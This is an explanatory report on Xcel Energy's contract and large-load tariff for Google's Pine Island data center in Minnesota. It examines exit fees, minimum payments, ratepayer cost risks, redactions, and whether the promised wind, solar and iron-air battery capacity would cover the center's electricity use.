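The new grid equipment that Xcel Energy says Google will pay for includes the larger North Rochester substation and the line to the site.

Xcel would own this equipment even though Google paid for it. Utilities call this payment a contribution in aid of construction, and the PUC now requires it for every upgrade that a customer under the tariff needs. Because the customer pays, ratepayers do not owe Xcel's shareholders a return on the equipment. Xcel's draft would also require the customer to pay in advance, so that Xcel is not left with a half-built line and an unpaid bill.

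Before signing a contract, Xcel uses engineering studies to identify the upgrades that a customer's new demand makes necessary, and the customer pays for those. A line that ends at Google's substations is clearly for Google, but a stronger transformer 50 miles away might serve both a data center and several growing towns. How much Google pays beyond the immediate connection therefore depends partly on which upgrades the engineers attribute to its demand.

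### The price of the power

Google would get no discount on its transmission rates, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Google Data Center Deal Will Save Xcel Energy Customers* (2026). Utilities sometimes offer such discounts to attract large employers.

A bill under Xcel's proposed tariff has three basic parts. The customer charge is a flat $9,000 a month, which is trivial for a data center. The energy charge depends on how many kilowatt-hours the customer uses. The demand charge depends on the customer's highest 15-minute power draw of the month, counting only weekdays from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., and it pays for the plants and lines that Xcel must have ready to meet that peak. Xcel also adds fuel costs and several smaller adjustments.

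Xcel deliberately moved costs from the energy charge to the demand charge. It can do little if a customer runs fewer computers than planned and buys less energy, but it can require the customer to pay for the capacity Xcel has set aside.

Before signing, Xcel also runs an incremental cost test like the one in its Colorado tariff. The test compares the customer's forecast revenue with the costs the customer would add, including energy, new power plants and regional transmission fees. Xcel serves several states and divides some of its expenses among them by peak demand, so a big new customer in Minnesota raises the share that Minnesotans pay, and the test counts that increase too. If the forecast revenue doesn't cover all these costs, the contract has to include extra payments to make up the difference.

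The test relies heavily on Xcel's own forecasts. When Xcel proposed it, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2025) called it opaque and warned that minimum payments and exit fees could not fully protect other customers if the underlying rates were wrong. The Minnesota Public Utilities Commission (PUC) kept the test but ordered Xcel to file clearer assumptions, supporting data and cost estimates. In an April notice, the PUC said the state Department of Commerce, which reviews utility filings, had asked for $250,000 to hire a consultant on how to track and assign the costs of the new data centers.

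### The minimum payment, and why two figures circulate

A minimum demand charge requires a customer to pay for at least a set share of the capacity it reserves, even in months when it uses less, because Xcel has built or bought enough capacity to supply the full reservation. For example, with a 75 percent minimum, a customer that reserves 100 megawatts and uses only 40 would pay demand charges on 75 megawatts.

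The minimum grows with the data center. If a contract reserved 200 megawatts for the first year of the ramp, a 75 percent minimum would be 150 megawatts that year, even if the reservation grew later.

Xcel Energy proposed a minimum of 75 percent in July 2025. Its list of proposed protections, in an information sheet on Pine Island's website, gave the same figure. In May 2026, after hearing from the attorney general's office and the Department of Commerce, the PUC raised the minimum to 80 percent in the approved tariff. It raised the share used to calculate the exit fee to match. Google's contract predates the increase and may still contain the lower figure.

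If it does, Google would have trouble arguing that 80 percent is too much, because its Michigan contracts require it to pay for at least 80 percent of the maximum energy it could use. Even so, Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, wants Google to pay more of the potential costs up front and higher fees if it leaves early.

### Leaving early

A customer under the tariff can leave before its contract ends if it gives 24 months' notice and pays an exit fee. In Xcel's draft, the fee is the minimum demand charge multiplied by the number of months left in the contract, up to 120. The customer would also owe the rest of any extra payments required by the cost test.

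The 120-month limit matters most in the early years. A customer that gave notice at the end of its second year would have 13 years left but would owe a fee covering only ten of them. Elsewhere in the same filing, Xcel says the fee covers the minimum bill for the rest of the contract, which is true only when ten years or fewer remain.

It is also unclear whether the ten years, which the draft counts from the date of the notice, include the two years of ordinary bills the customer pays before it leaves. If they do, the fee covers at most eight years after the customer leaves. If they don't, Xcel collects the fee for the full ten years in addition to those bills.

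A customer can also reduce its reserved capacity without ending the contract. It must give 12 months' notice and pay a fee, which Xcel calculates in the same way as the exit fee but only on the capacity the customer gives up. Without this rule, a company could avoid most of the exit fee by cutting its reservation to almost nothing.

### An illustration of the payments

Xcel's proposed rates allow an estimate of what these terms would be worth. The demand charge was $24.66 per kilowatt per month from October to May and $29.25 from June to September. Customers connected at high voltage, as Google would be, would pay $3.35 less each month, or about $274 per kilowatt over a year.

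The illustrative figures below assume that Google reserves 780 megawatts, one of the published estimates of the project's demand, and has finished its ramp period. They use the rates from Xcel's 2025 proposal, which may differ from those in Google's contract.

| | 75% minimum | 80% minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity billed even if unused | 585 MW | 624 MW |
| Minimum demand charges per year | $160 million | $171 million |
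| Exit fee with eight years counted | $1.28 billion | $1.37 billion |
| Exit fee with ten years counted | $1.60 billion | $1.71 billion |

The increase from 75 to 80 percent is worth about $11 million a year in this example. It is unclear whether the exit fee covers eight years or ten, and the difference is over $300 million, so the length could matter more than the better-known percentage increase.

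These sums are large, but they guarantee only part of the full bill. If the data center ran at 780 megawatts around the clock, it would owe about $214 million a year in demand charges and roughly $107 million in energy charges, before fuel and other adjustments. A 75 percent minimum would secure about half of that total. Xcel would not lose the entire other half, because it would save some money if Google used less power.

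### Security for the payments

The tariff requires "sufficient credit support" in case the customer cannot pay the exit fee of more than a billion dollars. This can be a guarantee from the customer's parent company, a cash deposit or a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay if the customer fails to. Xcel negotiates the form and amount with each customer, and the PUC reviews them.

The parent guarantee is probably the most important of the three for Pine Island. Echo Zone signed the contract, and a subsidiary set up for one project may own little else. Google could easily afford the fee, but a subsidiary's creditor normally can't collect from the parent unless the parent has agreed to pay. The tariff also allows a customer to transfer its contract to a successor or affiliate, on conditions that Xcel can set, including new security. This would matter if Google sold the data center.

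### The Clean Energy Accelerator Charge

Most of these terms are meant to make Google pay for what it uses or reserves. Google would also pay, through the Clean Energy Accelerator Charge, to add 1,400 megawatts of wind, 200 of solar, and 300 of iron-air batteries made by Form Energy to the grid, according to Kobor.

Google and Xcel first agree on the mix, and Xcel then adds the projects to its grid. Xcel's executives have talked about the utility building the wind and solar itself, although S&P Global wrote that Google had "committed to procuring" the capacity, which might suggest that Google would buy it directly. The new plants would supply the whole grid, not just the data center. Google would pay Xcel through the charge, and both companies say other customers would pay no more than they otherwise would.

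That last promise can mean two things. For example, if a battery cost $100 million a year and saved Xcel $60 million a year on other plants, Google could pay the full $100 million, and other customers' bills would fall. Or Google could pay only the extra $40 million, and other customers would pay $60 million for the battery instead of for other plants, so their bills would stay the same. Both versions fit the companies' promise not to shift costs, but in the second, other customers depend on Xcel having estimated the savings correctly.

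Google would also contribute $50 million to Capacity*Connect, a program through which Xcel plans to put 200 megawatts of smaller batteries at local businesses and other places where the grid needs capacity, according to Latitude Media's *With Form Energy deal, Google’s clean transition tariff is growing up*. Xcel would own and operate the batteries. The program already existed when Google joined, so the money may pay for batteries that Xcel was going to install anyway. In that case, other customers would benefit by paying less for those batteries.

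### The model from Nevada

Google modeled the charge on NV Energy's Clean Transition Tariff. It is using that tariff to bring more geothermal power onto Nevada's grid, according to Trellis' *Google gets ahead of bring your own data center power movement*.

Companies that want clean power often sign a contract directly with a wind or solar developer but still buy their electricity from the local utility. The utility may have had no say in what the developer built or where. Under the Nevada model, the utility adds the new source to its own system, and Google pays for it through its electric service. The utility can then plan around the source, and regulators can examine the terms.

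In Nevada, Google is paying for geothermal power, which draws heat from underground and can run day and night, much as a data center does. Most of the Minnesota package is wind, which depends on the weather. Latitude Media described the Pine Island deal as a larger version of a model that Google had spent a year and a half proving in Nevada, now applied to a place with different incentives, geography and utility needs. The Nevada deal is good evidence that a utility can work with this kind of charge, but much weaker evidence of what 1,900 megawatts of wind, solar and batteries will cost in Minnesota.

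### Who could claim the clean power

Electricity from a wind farm mixes with all the other power on the grid, so companies and utilities track it with renewable energy credits. A plant earns one credit for each megawatt-hour it generates, and whoever holds the credit can claim to have used that clean power. If two parties claimed it, they would count the same electricity twice.

Public descriptions of the Pine Island deal do not specify who would hold the credits. Google could use them toward its goal of running on carbon-free energy by 2030. Xcel could use them to meet Minnesota's clean electricity standards, and the PUC now requires it to show that the power for each very large customer under the tariff meets those standards.

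The question has come up in Colorado, where Xcel is seeking approval for its large-load terms. In *Answer Testimony of Alexander Squires Lopez*, the witness asked regulators to give the credits to the customers that fund the new resources, unless the parties explicitly agree otherwise. He also asked for safeguards against double counting. Minnesota's regulators could take the same approach or leave the matter to the contract. If Google gets the credits, Xcel might need other clean power to meet the state standards for its remaining customers.

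### The terms that remain secret

According to the Minnesota Public Utilities Commission, the details that a utility may be able to withhold from the public version of a contract include a customer's expected demand, construction costs, construction timelines, and detailed rates that differ from the standard tariff. These are most of the numbers needed to replace the illustrative figures above with real ones.

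Xcel wanted to make some of this secrecy standard, and its draft tariff requires the customer's forecasts to be labeled "Highly Confidential – Trade Secret". A plausible commercial reason is that a competitor could use a forecast to work out how fast Google plans to add computers. The reason an estimate of the effect on household bills would need the same protection is less clear, and the attorney general's office complained that Xcel had not specifically explained some of its redactions.

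In its 5 June cover letter to the *Electric Service Agreement Amendment* (2026), Xcel Energy described the secret amendment as a newly executed provision and said that "no other terms or analysis are impacted". If so, the amendment adds to the deal without changing the price or the exit fee. Xcel argued that disclosing the amendment would weaken both companies in future negotiations over similar terms.

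Xcel's letter did not link the amendment to the stricter tariff, which the PUC had approved three weeks earlier. Xcel also said that no other terms were affected, so the amendment probably did not change the minimum payment to match the tariff.

Xcel labeled the information confidential, but the Minnesota Public Utilities Commission (PUC) reviews confidentiality requests under the state's public records law and decides what the public may see. The PUC's *Data Practices Policy* (2026) also explains how to request withheld material. In Legalectric's *Data Center EASs under scrutiny* (2026), utility blogger Carol Overland urged readers to study the contract and send the PUC comments "even with the redactions."

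## Could other Xcel customers end up paying?

Under a state law passed in 2025, other Xcel customers should not end up paying, but Xcel and the attorney general's office disagree about whether the Google contract meets that law. Xcel predicts that its other customers will save more than a billion dollars, while the office warns that they could face billions in costs. Both could be right, because Xcel's prediction covers the 15 years of the contract and much of the office's concern is about the years after that.

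### The legal test

The legislature passed the law, now section 216B.1622 of the Minnesota Statutes, in June 2025 with votes from both parties. When the PUC reviews a tariff or contract for a very large customer, it "must consider how best to achieve" several required outcomes. One is that "all costs attributable to the utility's very large customers" go to those customers as a class. Another is that the terms protect other customers from being "placed at risk for paying stranded costs". Under that wording, a contract could fail the test if it exposed other customers to stranded costs, even if they never had to pay any.

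The meaning of "attributable" is already in dispute. In April 2025, before the law passed, the PUC ordered Xcel to write a tariff charging very large customers their incremental costs, meaning the extra costs of adding them to the system. *Comments of the Office of the Attorney General*, filed in October 2025 by the Minnesota office's utilities division, argues that the legislature set a higher standard. Other sections of the same statutory chapter use the term "incremental cost", so lawmakers presumably chose a broader term on purpose.

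On this reading, Google should also help pay for Xcel's existing plants and lines, as every other customer does. The argument is persuasive, but it does not establish how large that contribution should be. The office itself expected debate over what the phrase covers, and the instruction to "consider how best" gives the commissioners some discretion.

### Why a very large customer is different

New customers have usually been good for everyone else on the grid. The imaginary utility in Xcel's argument for the project has $1 billion in fixed costs and sells 10 million megawatt-hours a year, so it charges $100 per megawatt-hour to cover those costs. If a new factory uses 100,000 megawatt-hours a year and can run on the existing plants and lines, the same $1 billion is spread over slightly more sales, and the charge falls to about $99.

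Now suppose a new data center uses 6 million megawatt-hours a year, and the utility has to build plants and lines that cost $900 million a year to serve it. At the old rate, the data center would pay $600 million a year toward those costs. If the utility averages old and new costs across all its customers, the rate rises to $118.75 per megawatt-hour. The data center then pays more than it would at the old rate but less than it costs to serve, and existing customers pay an extra $187.5 million a year.

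The Minnesota Attorney General's Office called the first kind of growth incremental and the second transformational, terms it took from a 2024 study of Virginia data centers by the consulting firm E3. The study concluded that transformational growth was unlikely to benefit other customers under existing rate structures. The office also quoted a witness for Arizona Public Service, that state's largest utility, who said the usual method of dividing costs would make homes and small businesses pay for growth that mostly came from large users. Her testimony is somewhat more credible because utilities generally want to attract large customers.

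The office acknowledged that Virginia has far more data centers than Minnesota. But even the lowest published figure for the Pine Island data center's demand, 750 megawatts, is a tenth of Minnesota's average electricity use, so it is hard to regard Google as an ordinary new customer.

### What the incremental cost test can miss

Xcel's main safeguard is the incremental cost test, which forecasts whether a customer's payments will cover the costs that customer adds. In the example above, an accurate forecast would show that the data center's payments at the old rate fall $300 million short of the cost of serving it, and the contract would have to make up the difference. If the utility had forecast only $600 million in new costs, the data center would have passed the test.

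New power plants are the most expensive item in the forecast, and Xcel's 2025 proposal included only one sentence on how it would estimate their cost. Xcel planned to use "generic resource costs" drawn from market reports and its own estimates, rather than the cost of the plants it built. For an earlier data center, owned by Meta, Xcel had based the estimate on a gas turbine it might need in the future. But wind, solar and batteries made up 77 percent of the additional capacity in Xcel's long-term plan for a future with many data centers.

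Using a generic figure avoids the unfairness of charging nothing to a data center that arrives when Xcel has power to spare, then charging the next one for a whole new plant because the spare power is gone. But the figure has to be close to what Xcel really spends, and outsiders have had trouble checking that. When the Minnesota Attorney General's Office asked Xcel to explain the formulas in the Meta test, the company replied that there were tens of thousands of them and that explaining each was "not practical". Many of the key values in the spreadsheet it supplied were typed in as numbers, with no formulas.

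Xcel also had no plan to compare the forecast with what happened. It told the office that it would not assign any costs directly to very large customers, apart from their grid connections, and that "all resources will be system resources". Without separate accounts, nobody could tell in year eight whether the forecast made in year one had been right.

The office also applied the test to an ordinary home, asking Xcel to calculate the incremental costs of a customer using 750 kilowatt-hours a month. The result is secret, but the office concluded that such a household pays well over its incremental costs under both high and low estimates. A data center that paid only its incremental costs would therefore contribute less to the existing system, relative to the costs it adds, than an ordinary home does.

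Some costs fall outside the test. If investors see Xcel as riskier because it is building so much for a few customers, they may want a higher return on everything it owns. Xcel valued the assets on which it earns a return at $13.2 billion in 2025, so raising that return by a tenth of a percentage point would cost customers about $13 million a year. Data centers across the region may also push up wholesale power and natural gas prices. Google would be only one cause, and it would be hard to call its share "attributable" to Xcel's customers in the law's sense.

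The Minnesota Public Utilities Commission (PUC) accepted several of these criticisms when it approved the large-load tariff in May 2026. Besides asking for better data, it put very large customers in a separate class and decided that all customer classes would share any additional revenue from them. The separate class is probably the more important change, because it lets regulators see what these customers cost as a group. Fresh Energy's *Regulatory Update* (2026) also linked the new class to assigning costs accurately in future rate cases, when the PUC resets a utility's rates.

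In *Minnesota Puts Data Centers on the Hook for Clean Energy*, the Environmental Law & Policy Center, a Midwestern legal nonprofit, welcomed the final order for giving "concrete direction" on how to treat the new class's costs in those cases. These groups praised the general rules, not Google's earlier contract. The PUC would have to make sure Google's costs go into the new class too.

### Xcel's estimate of the savings

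Xcel estimates that its other customers would save about $1.1 billion to $1.5 billion over 15 years, or about 2 percent a year on residential bills. The higher figure has been repeated most widely. A headline on the investor site 24/7 Wall St. cited savings of "up to" $1.5 billion, while Xcel's chief executive, Bob Frenzel, predicted savings of $1.5 billion. In *Making energy work better for Minnesota* (2026), an information sheet about the project, Xcel Energy promises that current customers will benefit.

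The estimate most likely comes from the incremental cost test, or something close to it. Xcel told regulators in 2025 that other customers benefit when a customer's forecast payments exceed the incremental cost of serving it, and that it had used the same test for earlier contracts. If so, the savings would be 15 years of payments from Google minus 15 years of forecast costs.

The range has at least two plausible explanations. Xcel may have run the forecast with less and more favorable assumptions. Or the two figures may describe the same savings before and after discounting. Savings of $100 million a year add up to $1.5 billion over 15 years, but are worth about $1.1 billion today if discounted at 4 percent a year. Utilities generally use higher discount rates, so the match may be a coincidence.

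The claim about residential bills is more consistent with the lower savings estimate than with the higher one, if all customers share the savings equally. The PUC's rate decision for 2025 equated $82.9 million with 2.3 percent, which implies that the affected revenue was about $3.6 billion a year. Spread evenly over 15 years, the lower estimate comes to about $73 million a year, or 2 percent of that revenue, and the higher one comes to $100 million, or 2.8 percent.

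The Minnesota Attorney General's Office cited a typical bill of $1,484 a year for a home using 750 kilowatt-hours a month, and 2 percent of that is a modest $30 or so. But the total of $100 million a year would offset nearly half of the increases that the Minnesota Public Utilities Commission allowed Xcel for 2025 and 2026 combined.

The predicted savings would disappear if serving Google cost $15 more per megawatt-hour than Xcel expects and Google did not pay the difference. A 750-megawatt data center running around the clock would use about 98.6 million megawatt-hours over 15 years. Spread over that use, the predicted savings come to between $11 and $15 per megawatt-hour. For comparison, under the rates Xcel proposed in 2025, a customer like Google would pay about $47 per megawatt-hour in demand and energy charges, before fuel.

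That margin is reasonable for a forecast of next year's costs but thin for a forecast of costs in 2040. Google would share some unexpected costs, such as higher fuel prices, because Xcel passes those on to all its customers. Underestimating the cost of new plants is more worrying, because Xcel's 2025 proposal had no way to raise a customer's payments later if costs turned out higher than forecast.

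### The attorney general's October filing

The Minnesota Attorney General's Office, whose utilities division represents households and small businesses before the Public Utilities Commission, raised these problems again on 1 October 2026, this time about the Google contract itself. It said customers "may in fact face billions of dollars of costs". MPR News described the possible cost as millions of dollars and perhaps more than a billion.

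MPR News pointed out that Attorney General Keith Ellison was in a tight race for reelection at the time. The race probably didn't shape his position much. His office had asked the PUC to investigate the risks of very large customers in December 2024, long before Google announced the project. Ellison's Republican opponent, Ron Schutz, agreed in a debate that the attorney general should step in if a data center contract broke the law and pushed costs onto households.

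Xcel disagreed with Ellison's view of the contract. It told MPR News that large users must cover their own costs without raising costs for other customers or making service less reliable. Google also denied that others would pay more, and both companies said ratepayers would benefit from the cleaner energy. These replies restate a goal that everyone shares, but Ellison's office was asking Xcel to add evidence to the record that the contract achieves it.

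### What happens in year 16

The office's first objection is that some costs could outlast the contract. Utilities recover the cost of a power plant over its expected life, which is often 25 or 30 years for a wind or solar farm. Google's commitment lasts 15 years. If Google left after that, it would owe no exit fee, but Xcel could still be charging customers for plants it had built to meet Google's demand.

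Suppose Xcel spends $1 billion on a wind farm, recovers the cost in equal parts over 25 years, and earns a 7 percent return on the unpaid balance. After 15 years, $400 million is left. Paying that off over the next ten years would cost $554 million, including the return. If the wind farm had a 30-year life instead, $500 million would be left after year 15, and paying it off over the remaining 15 years would cost $780 million.

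Other customers would not lose all of that, because the wind farm would still produce electricity. Xcel could sell the power on the regional wholesale market and credit the proceeds to its customers, or use it instead of buying other power. The figures below assume the wind farm produces 1.75 million megawatt-hours a year. The price is what Xcel earns per megawatt-hour after operating costs.

| Net price per megawatt-hour | 25-year plant | 30-year plant |
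|---|---|---|
| $20 | $204 million short | $255 million short |
| $30 | $29 million short | $8 million ahead |
| $40 | $146 million ahead | $270 million ahead |

With these assumptions, customers roughly break even at $30. They might get less, because wind farms in one region tend to produce at the same times, which lowers the value of their power, and Google's departure would leave the area with more electricity than it needed. The ten-year federal tax credit for wind production would also have run out. But by then Xcel might need the power for electric cars, heat pumps or another data center, and a wind farm that was already half paid for could be a cheap way to supply it.

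Ellison's figure of "billions" is believable as the amount at risk, but customers would lose that much only if the investments were bigger or power prices were very low. By the same calculation, if all the new plants cost $4 billion and had similar lives, the unpaid balance after 15 years would be $1.6 billion to $2 billion. The loss after selling the power would be much smaller, reaching about $1 billion only for the 30-year plants at the lowest price in the table.

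The savings estimate may miss this problem. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, Xcel's test converts a plant's cost into equal annual amounts. For the 25-year wind farm, that would be about $86 million a year, and a 15-year test would count 15 of those amounts and leave out the other ten. The amount charged to customers would start higher, at $110 million in the first year, because the return is largest while the plant is new. The difference evens out only if Google stays for the plant's whole life.

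Before Xcel filed the Google contract, the Minnesota Department of Commerce (2025) wrote in its comments on the tariff that a contract's length should reflect "the full depreciation term" of what a utility builds for the customer, meaning the period over which the utility recovers the cost. When the department asked Xcel what length would be reasonable, the company answered that terms of 15 to 30 years were "generally appropriate", depending on the customer and the plants. Google's contract is for 15 years, the shortest term in that range.

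Even so, the department recommended approving 15 years as the tariff's minimum, because the PUC could require more in a particular contract. For Google, the PUC could extend the term, or keep it at 15 years and have Google pay off the new plants in that time. Google's Clean Energy Accelerator Charge might already do that, which would resolve much of this objection, but it is not clear from public descriptions how quickly the charge pays for the plants.

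Google has accepted longer obligations in Michigan. Its proposed contracts there include a termination fee that differs depending on whether it leaves before or after the 15 years of guaranteed payments, Michigan Public reported. A similar fee in Minnesota would give other Xcel customers some protection in year 16.

The analysis above assumes that Google leaves. It might well stay, since moving a working data center is expensive. It would then keep paying for power at whatever rates applied, and other customers would be better off than in any row of the table. But the law requires protection against the risk that Google leaves, and its likely incentive to stay doesn't give customers contractual protection.

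### If Google leaves early

Ellison argues that the risk to other customers would be greater if Google ended its 15-year contract early. Xcel points to the exit fee, which could exceed a billion dollars. That would be far more protection than most customers offer a utility.

The exit fee replaces only part of what Google would have paid, because it leaves out energy charges. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office warned in 2025 that the minimum payment and exit fee Xcel proposed would not guarantee that Xcel recovered even the estimated incremental costs. The approved tariff sets higher percentages, which reduce the possible shortfall but don't eliminate it.

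Second, an exit fee based on the months left in the contract can't cover the years after the contract's original end date. If Google left after year five, $800 million of the 25-year wind farm's cost would still be unpaid. The fee would help with costs up to year 15 at most, and customers would then face the same ten years of payments as if Google had stayed for the full contract.

Selling the power would reduce these losses too, and sooner. Xcel would also save on fuel and wholesale purchases once Google stopped using electricity. Other customers' losses would depend on how quickly Xcel found another use for the plants. A line that runs only to Google's site has no other use, so it matters that Google pays for it in advance.

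### The redacted amounts

Xcel has redacted most of the dollar amounts that would settle this argument, and Ellison's office has objected both to how much the company withheld and to the lack of explanation.

Under the Minnesota statute that Xcel relies on, information can qualify as a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because competitors do not know it. The price Google negotiated could well meet that definition. An estimate of the effect on household bills probably would not, unless someone could calculate the price from it.

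The June amendment illustrates the complaint about missing reasons. Xcel Energy had to describe the secret material in the cover letter and state why it was important. Under "Importance", the company wrote that the amendment "comprises highly confidential trade secret information", which shows that Xcel wants to keep the material secret but doesn't explain why it is important.

Ellison's staff can read the confidential versions because they work for a government agency, so their criticism of the contract is based on its actual terms. The secrecy hinders groups outside government more. Xcel has asked to show the June amendment only to government agencies, which would keep consumer advocates like the Citizens Utility Board from testing its terms. The board, a nonprofit that represents residential and small-business customers, persuaded the PUC to extend the tariff to some customers below 100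 megawatts.

Xcel could answer much of the criticism without revealing Google's price by publishing the yearly savings it expects, the plant lifespans it assumes, and the balance it expects to remain unpaid after year 15. A range for each would be enough to show whether the 15-year estimate leaves out a large unpaid balance.

### The decision before the PUC

On 22 October 2026 the commissioners took up two procedural questions, the redactions and a possible contested-case hearing. In a contested case, which resembles a trial, an administrative law judge hears sworn witnesses, lets the parties question them, and sends findings and a recommendation to the PUC. Ellison's office could cross-examine the people who built Xcel's forecast, which written comments do not allow. But a hearing would take months, and Xcel wants to build the wind and solar projects before their tax credits expire.

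Neither question determines whether the contract may take effect, and no ruling on that had become public by early December. The commissioners could still fix some of the problems by attaching conditions, such as requiring Xcel to track its actual spending on Google and adjust Google's payments if the forecast proves wrong. The Department of Commerce's request for a consultant suggests that regulators are at least preparing for that work.

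In an interview with Howland (2026), in *Utilities should consider ‘taking a breather’ from rate cases*, the PUC's vice chair, Joseph Sullivan, discussed his concerns about "overly complex data center cost allocation" and about the public's declining trust in institutions. These concerns are related. Separate accounts and yearly adjustments might divide costs more accurately, but few customers could follow them, and a utility with tens of thousands of formulas already has an advantage over anyone trying to check its work.

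Sullivan also suggested that utilities consider pausing rate cases, which he called "really painful" to file right now. A pause would spare customers some increases for a while. But it could also delay the savings Xcel has promised them, because Xcel's 2025 proposal would pass on any surplus from very large customers through future rate cases.

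## Would the new wind, solar and batteries cover the data center's use?

Over a year, the new wind and solar farms would probably generate about 80 percent of the electricity that a 780-megawatt data center uses at full power. If the computers averaged 80 percent of full power, the farms would generate roughly as much electricity in a year as the data center used. But they could not supply the data center at every hour, even with a very large battery. They would also fall far short if the finished site used as much power as the highest published estimate.

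### The projects behind the 1,900 megawatts

Xcel Energy would add 1,400 megawatts of wind, 200 of solar and 300 of iron-air batteries. Neither Kobor's announcement nor Xcel's information sheet gives the location or owner of any of these projects. In *Considerations for Environmental and Substantive Review*, Overland (2026) told the PUC in June that the companies should disclose these details. No public list of projects had appeared by early December.

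Overland thinks Xcel will probably put some or all of the projects near Pine Island because many transmission lines meet at the North Rochester substation. Her reasoning is stronger for the battery than for the wind farms. Xcel's long-term plan, which the PUC approved in 2025, includes 3,200 megawatts of new wind by 2030. Xcel expected 2,800 of those megawatts to use a new line from southwestern Minnesota to the Sherco coal site. If Google's wind farms follow that pattern, most of the turbines would be more than 100 miles from the data center.

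Xcel might own the new plants or buy their output from other companies, since it does both elsewhere. Utility Dive reported that Xcel is developing about 2,000 megawatts jointly with NextEra Energy, a large power company. The Minnesota Public Utilities Commission's April order, *Petition for Approval of Generator Projects for MISO ERAS* (2026), approved contracts for NextEra and another developer, Tenaska, to sell Xcel the use of two batteries.

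The wind and solar are to come first, followed by the battery in 2028. The power line to the site would enter service in winter 2029, according to the Minnesota Public Utilities Commission's *Application Completeness Determination* (2026). On that schedule, the clean power would arrive before the data center's main connection to the grid, which partly answers Hoffman's question about which would come first. But a large wind or solar farm in Minnesota needs its own site permit, so approval of Google's contract would not by itself allow Xcel to build one.

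### From capacity to yearly output

A plant's capacity is the most power it can produce at one moment. Wind turbines reach it only in strong winds, and solar panels only in bright sun. To estimate yearly output, engineers multiply the capacity by the 8,760 hours in a year and by the capacity factor, which is the plant's actual output as a share of what it would produce at full power all year.

This estimate assumes capacity factors of 42 percent for wind and 22 percent for solar, which are plausible for new projects in the region. The wind farms would generate about 5.15 million megawatt-hours a year and the solar farms about 0.39 million. The total of 5.54 million is an average of 632 megawatts, a third of the advertised 1,900 megawatts. The battery adds nothing to the total because it only stores electricity that other plants have generated.

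The table compares that output with several published figures for the data center's demand. Yearly use is in millions of megawatt-hours.

| Full demand | Use at full power | Share covered | Use at 80% of full power | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 MW | 6.57 | 84% | 5.26 | 105% |
| 780 MW | 6.83 | 81% | 5.47 | 101% |
| 1,100 MW | 9.64 | 57% | 7.71 | 72% |
| 2,700 MW | 23.65 | 23% | 18.92 | 29% |

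The 1,100-megawatt figure comes from Overland, who heard it at an open house about transmission lines. She says a table of magnetic fields in the application for the data center's power line contains a similar number. That number may describe what the line could carry rather than what Google expects to use.

The result depends more on the data center's size than on the weather assumptions. If the wind farms had a capacity factor of 35 percent, the new plants would cover 68 percent of a 780-megawatt load at full power, down from 81 percent. Covering the full load would require either a wind capacity factor of about 53 percent, which would be exceptional on land, or roughly 350 megawatts more wind on Xcel's system. Google could fund more projects if it expanded the site, but it did not promise any in its February announcement.

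Grid planners discount wind and solar further when they assess whether there will be enough power during peak demand. The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid across much of the central United States, credits a plant only with the capacity it is expected to deliver then. According to a state Department of Commerce analysis attached to the Minnesota Public Utilities Commission's April order, Xcel's modeling added 2,300 megawatts of solar, 1,800 of wind and 1,300 of batteries and gas turbines by 2031. Those 5,400 megawatts would count as only about 2,300.

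### How the iron-air battery works

Each cell of an iron-air battery contains an iron electrode, an electrode exposed to air, and a water-based liquid between them. When the battery discharges, oxygen from the air combines with the iron to form rust, and the reaction produces an electric current. When it charges, electricity turns the rust back into iron, and the cell releases the oxygen.

Iron is cheap, so a utility can afford enough of it to store several days' worth of electricity. Form Energy's iron-air battery for the Google project would hold about 30,000 megawatt-hours, according to Electrek's *A new Google data center triggers 1.9 GW of clean energy*, and Xcel calls it the largest battery project ever announced by that measure. A group of conventional batteries that Xcel proposed in 2025 would have nearly three times the power, 856 megawatts, but hold only 3,422 megawatt-hours. At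 full power, those batteries would be empty after four hours, while the iron-air battery could run for 100 hours.

The battery can deliver at most 300 megawatts at once, so it would supply up to 38 percent of a 780-megawatt load for those 100 hours. It could not supply the whole load, even for a shorter time.

The main drawback of iron-air batteries is that they return roughly 40 to 50 percent of the electricity used to charge them, while lithium-ion batteries return 85 percent or more. At 45 percent, Xcel would have to put in about 67,000 megawatt-hours to get 30,000 back. Ten full cycles a year would lose about 367,000 megawatt-hours, and the package would then cover 76 percent of a 780-megawatt load instead of 81 percent.

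The loss matters much less if the battery charges with wind power that would otherwise go unused. Operators sometimes order wind farms to cut their output because the grid has no room for it, a practice called curtailment. The Department of Commerce says Minnesota has substantial curtailment, and Xcel's modeling showed new batteries reducing it. But the department warned that the model ignores local bottlenecks between nearly all of Xcel's plants and customers. A battery can store surplus wind power only if the lines between it and the wind farms have room, so the value of Google's battery could depend heavily on its location, which is undisclosed.

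Iron-air batteries also have a short record in service. In 2024, Form broke ground in Cambridge, Minnesota, on a 1.5-megawatt, 150-megawatt-hour pilot for Great River Energy, another utility in the state. The Google battery would be 200 times as large. It would also be 30 times the size of the 10-megawatt Form battery that the PUC approved for Xcel's Sherco site in 2023. Even if the pilot succeeds, it is too new to show how well the cells will work after 10 or 15 years of use. If the Google battery performs poorly, the yearly energy total would barely change, but Xcel would need another source of power for calm weeks.

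### A calm week in winter

Tomich (2026) wrote in *Google, Xcel pitch large-scale renewables for data center* that the data center "will run on almost 2 gigawatts of renewable energy and batteries". This is a reasonable short summary of the announcement, but on a still January night the data center would also need power from other sources.

Suppose the new wind and solar farms average 10 percent of their capacity, or 160 megawatts, for a week. A 780-megawatt data center at full power would use about 131,000 megawatt-hours that week. The wind and solar farms would generate 27,000, and the battery would add 30,000 if it started full. Other plants would have to supply the remaining 74,000, or 57 percent. They would provide 320 megawatts while the battery was running and 620 after it was empty.

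If the wind farms averaged 70 percent of their capacity after the calm spell and the solar farms stayed at 10 percent, they would produce 220 megawatts more than the data center used, and filling the battery from that surplus would take almost 13 days. Xcel could fill it faster with power from the rest of its grid. But if a second calm spell came soon after the first, the battery might still be half empty.

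Electrek says the battery would store power for several days and release it when demand spikes, so Xcel might not save that power for weeks with little wind. Using it on a hot, windless afternoon might be best for Xcel's customers as a whole, even if that left less for the following night.

A yearly total does not show such shortages. The new plants could generate as much electricity in a year as the data center uses, even if gas plants supplied part of its power on many nights. To meet its hourly goal in Minnesota, Google would also need to count clean power from other plants on Xcel's grid.

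### What would run when the wind drops

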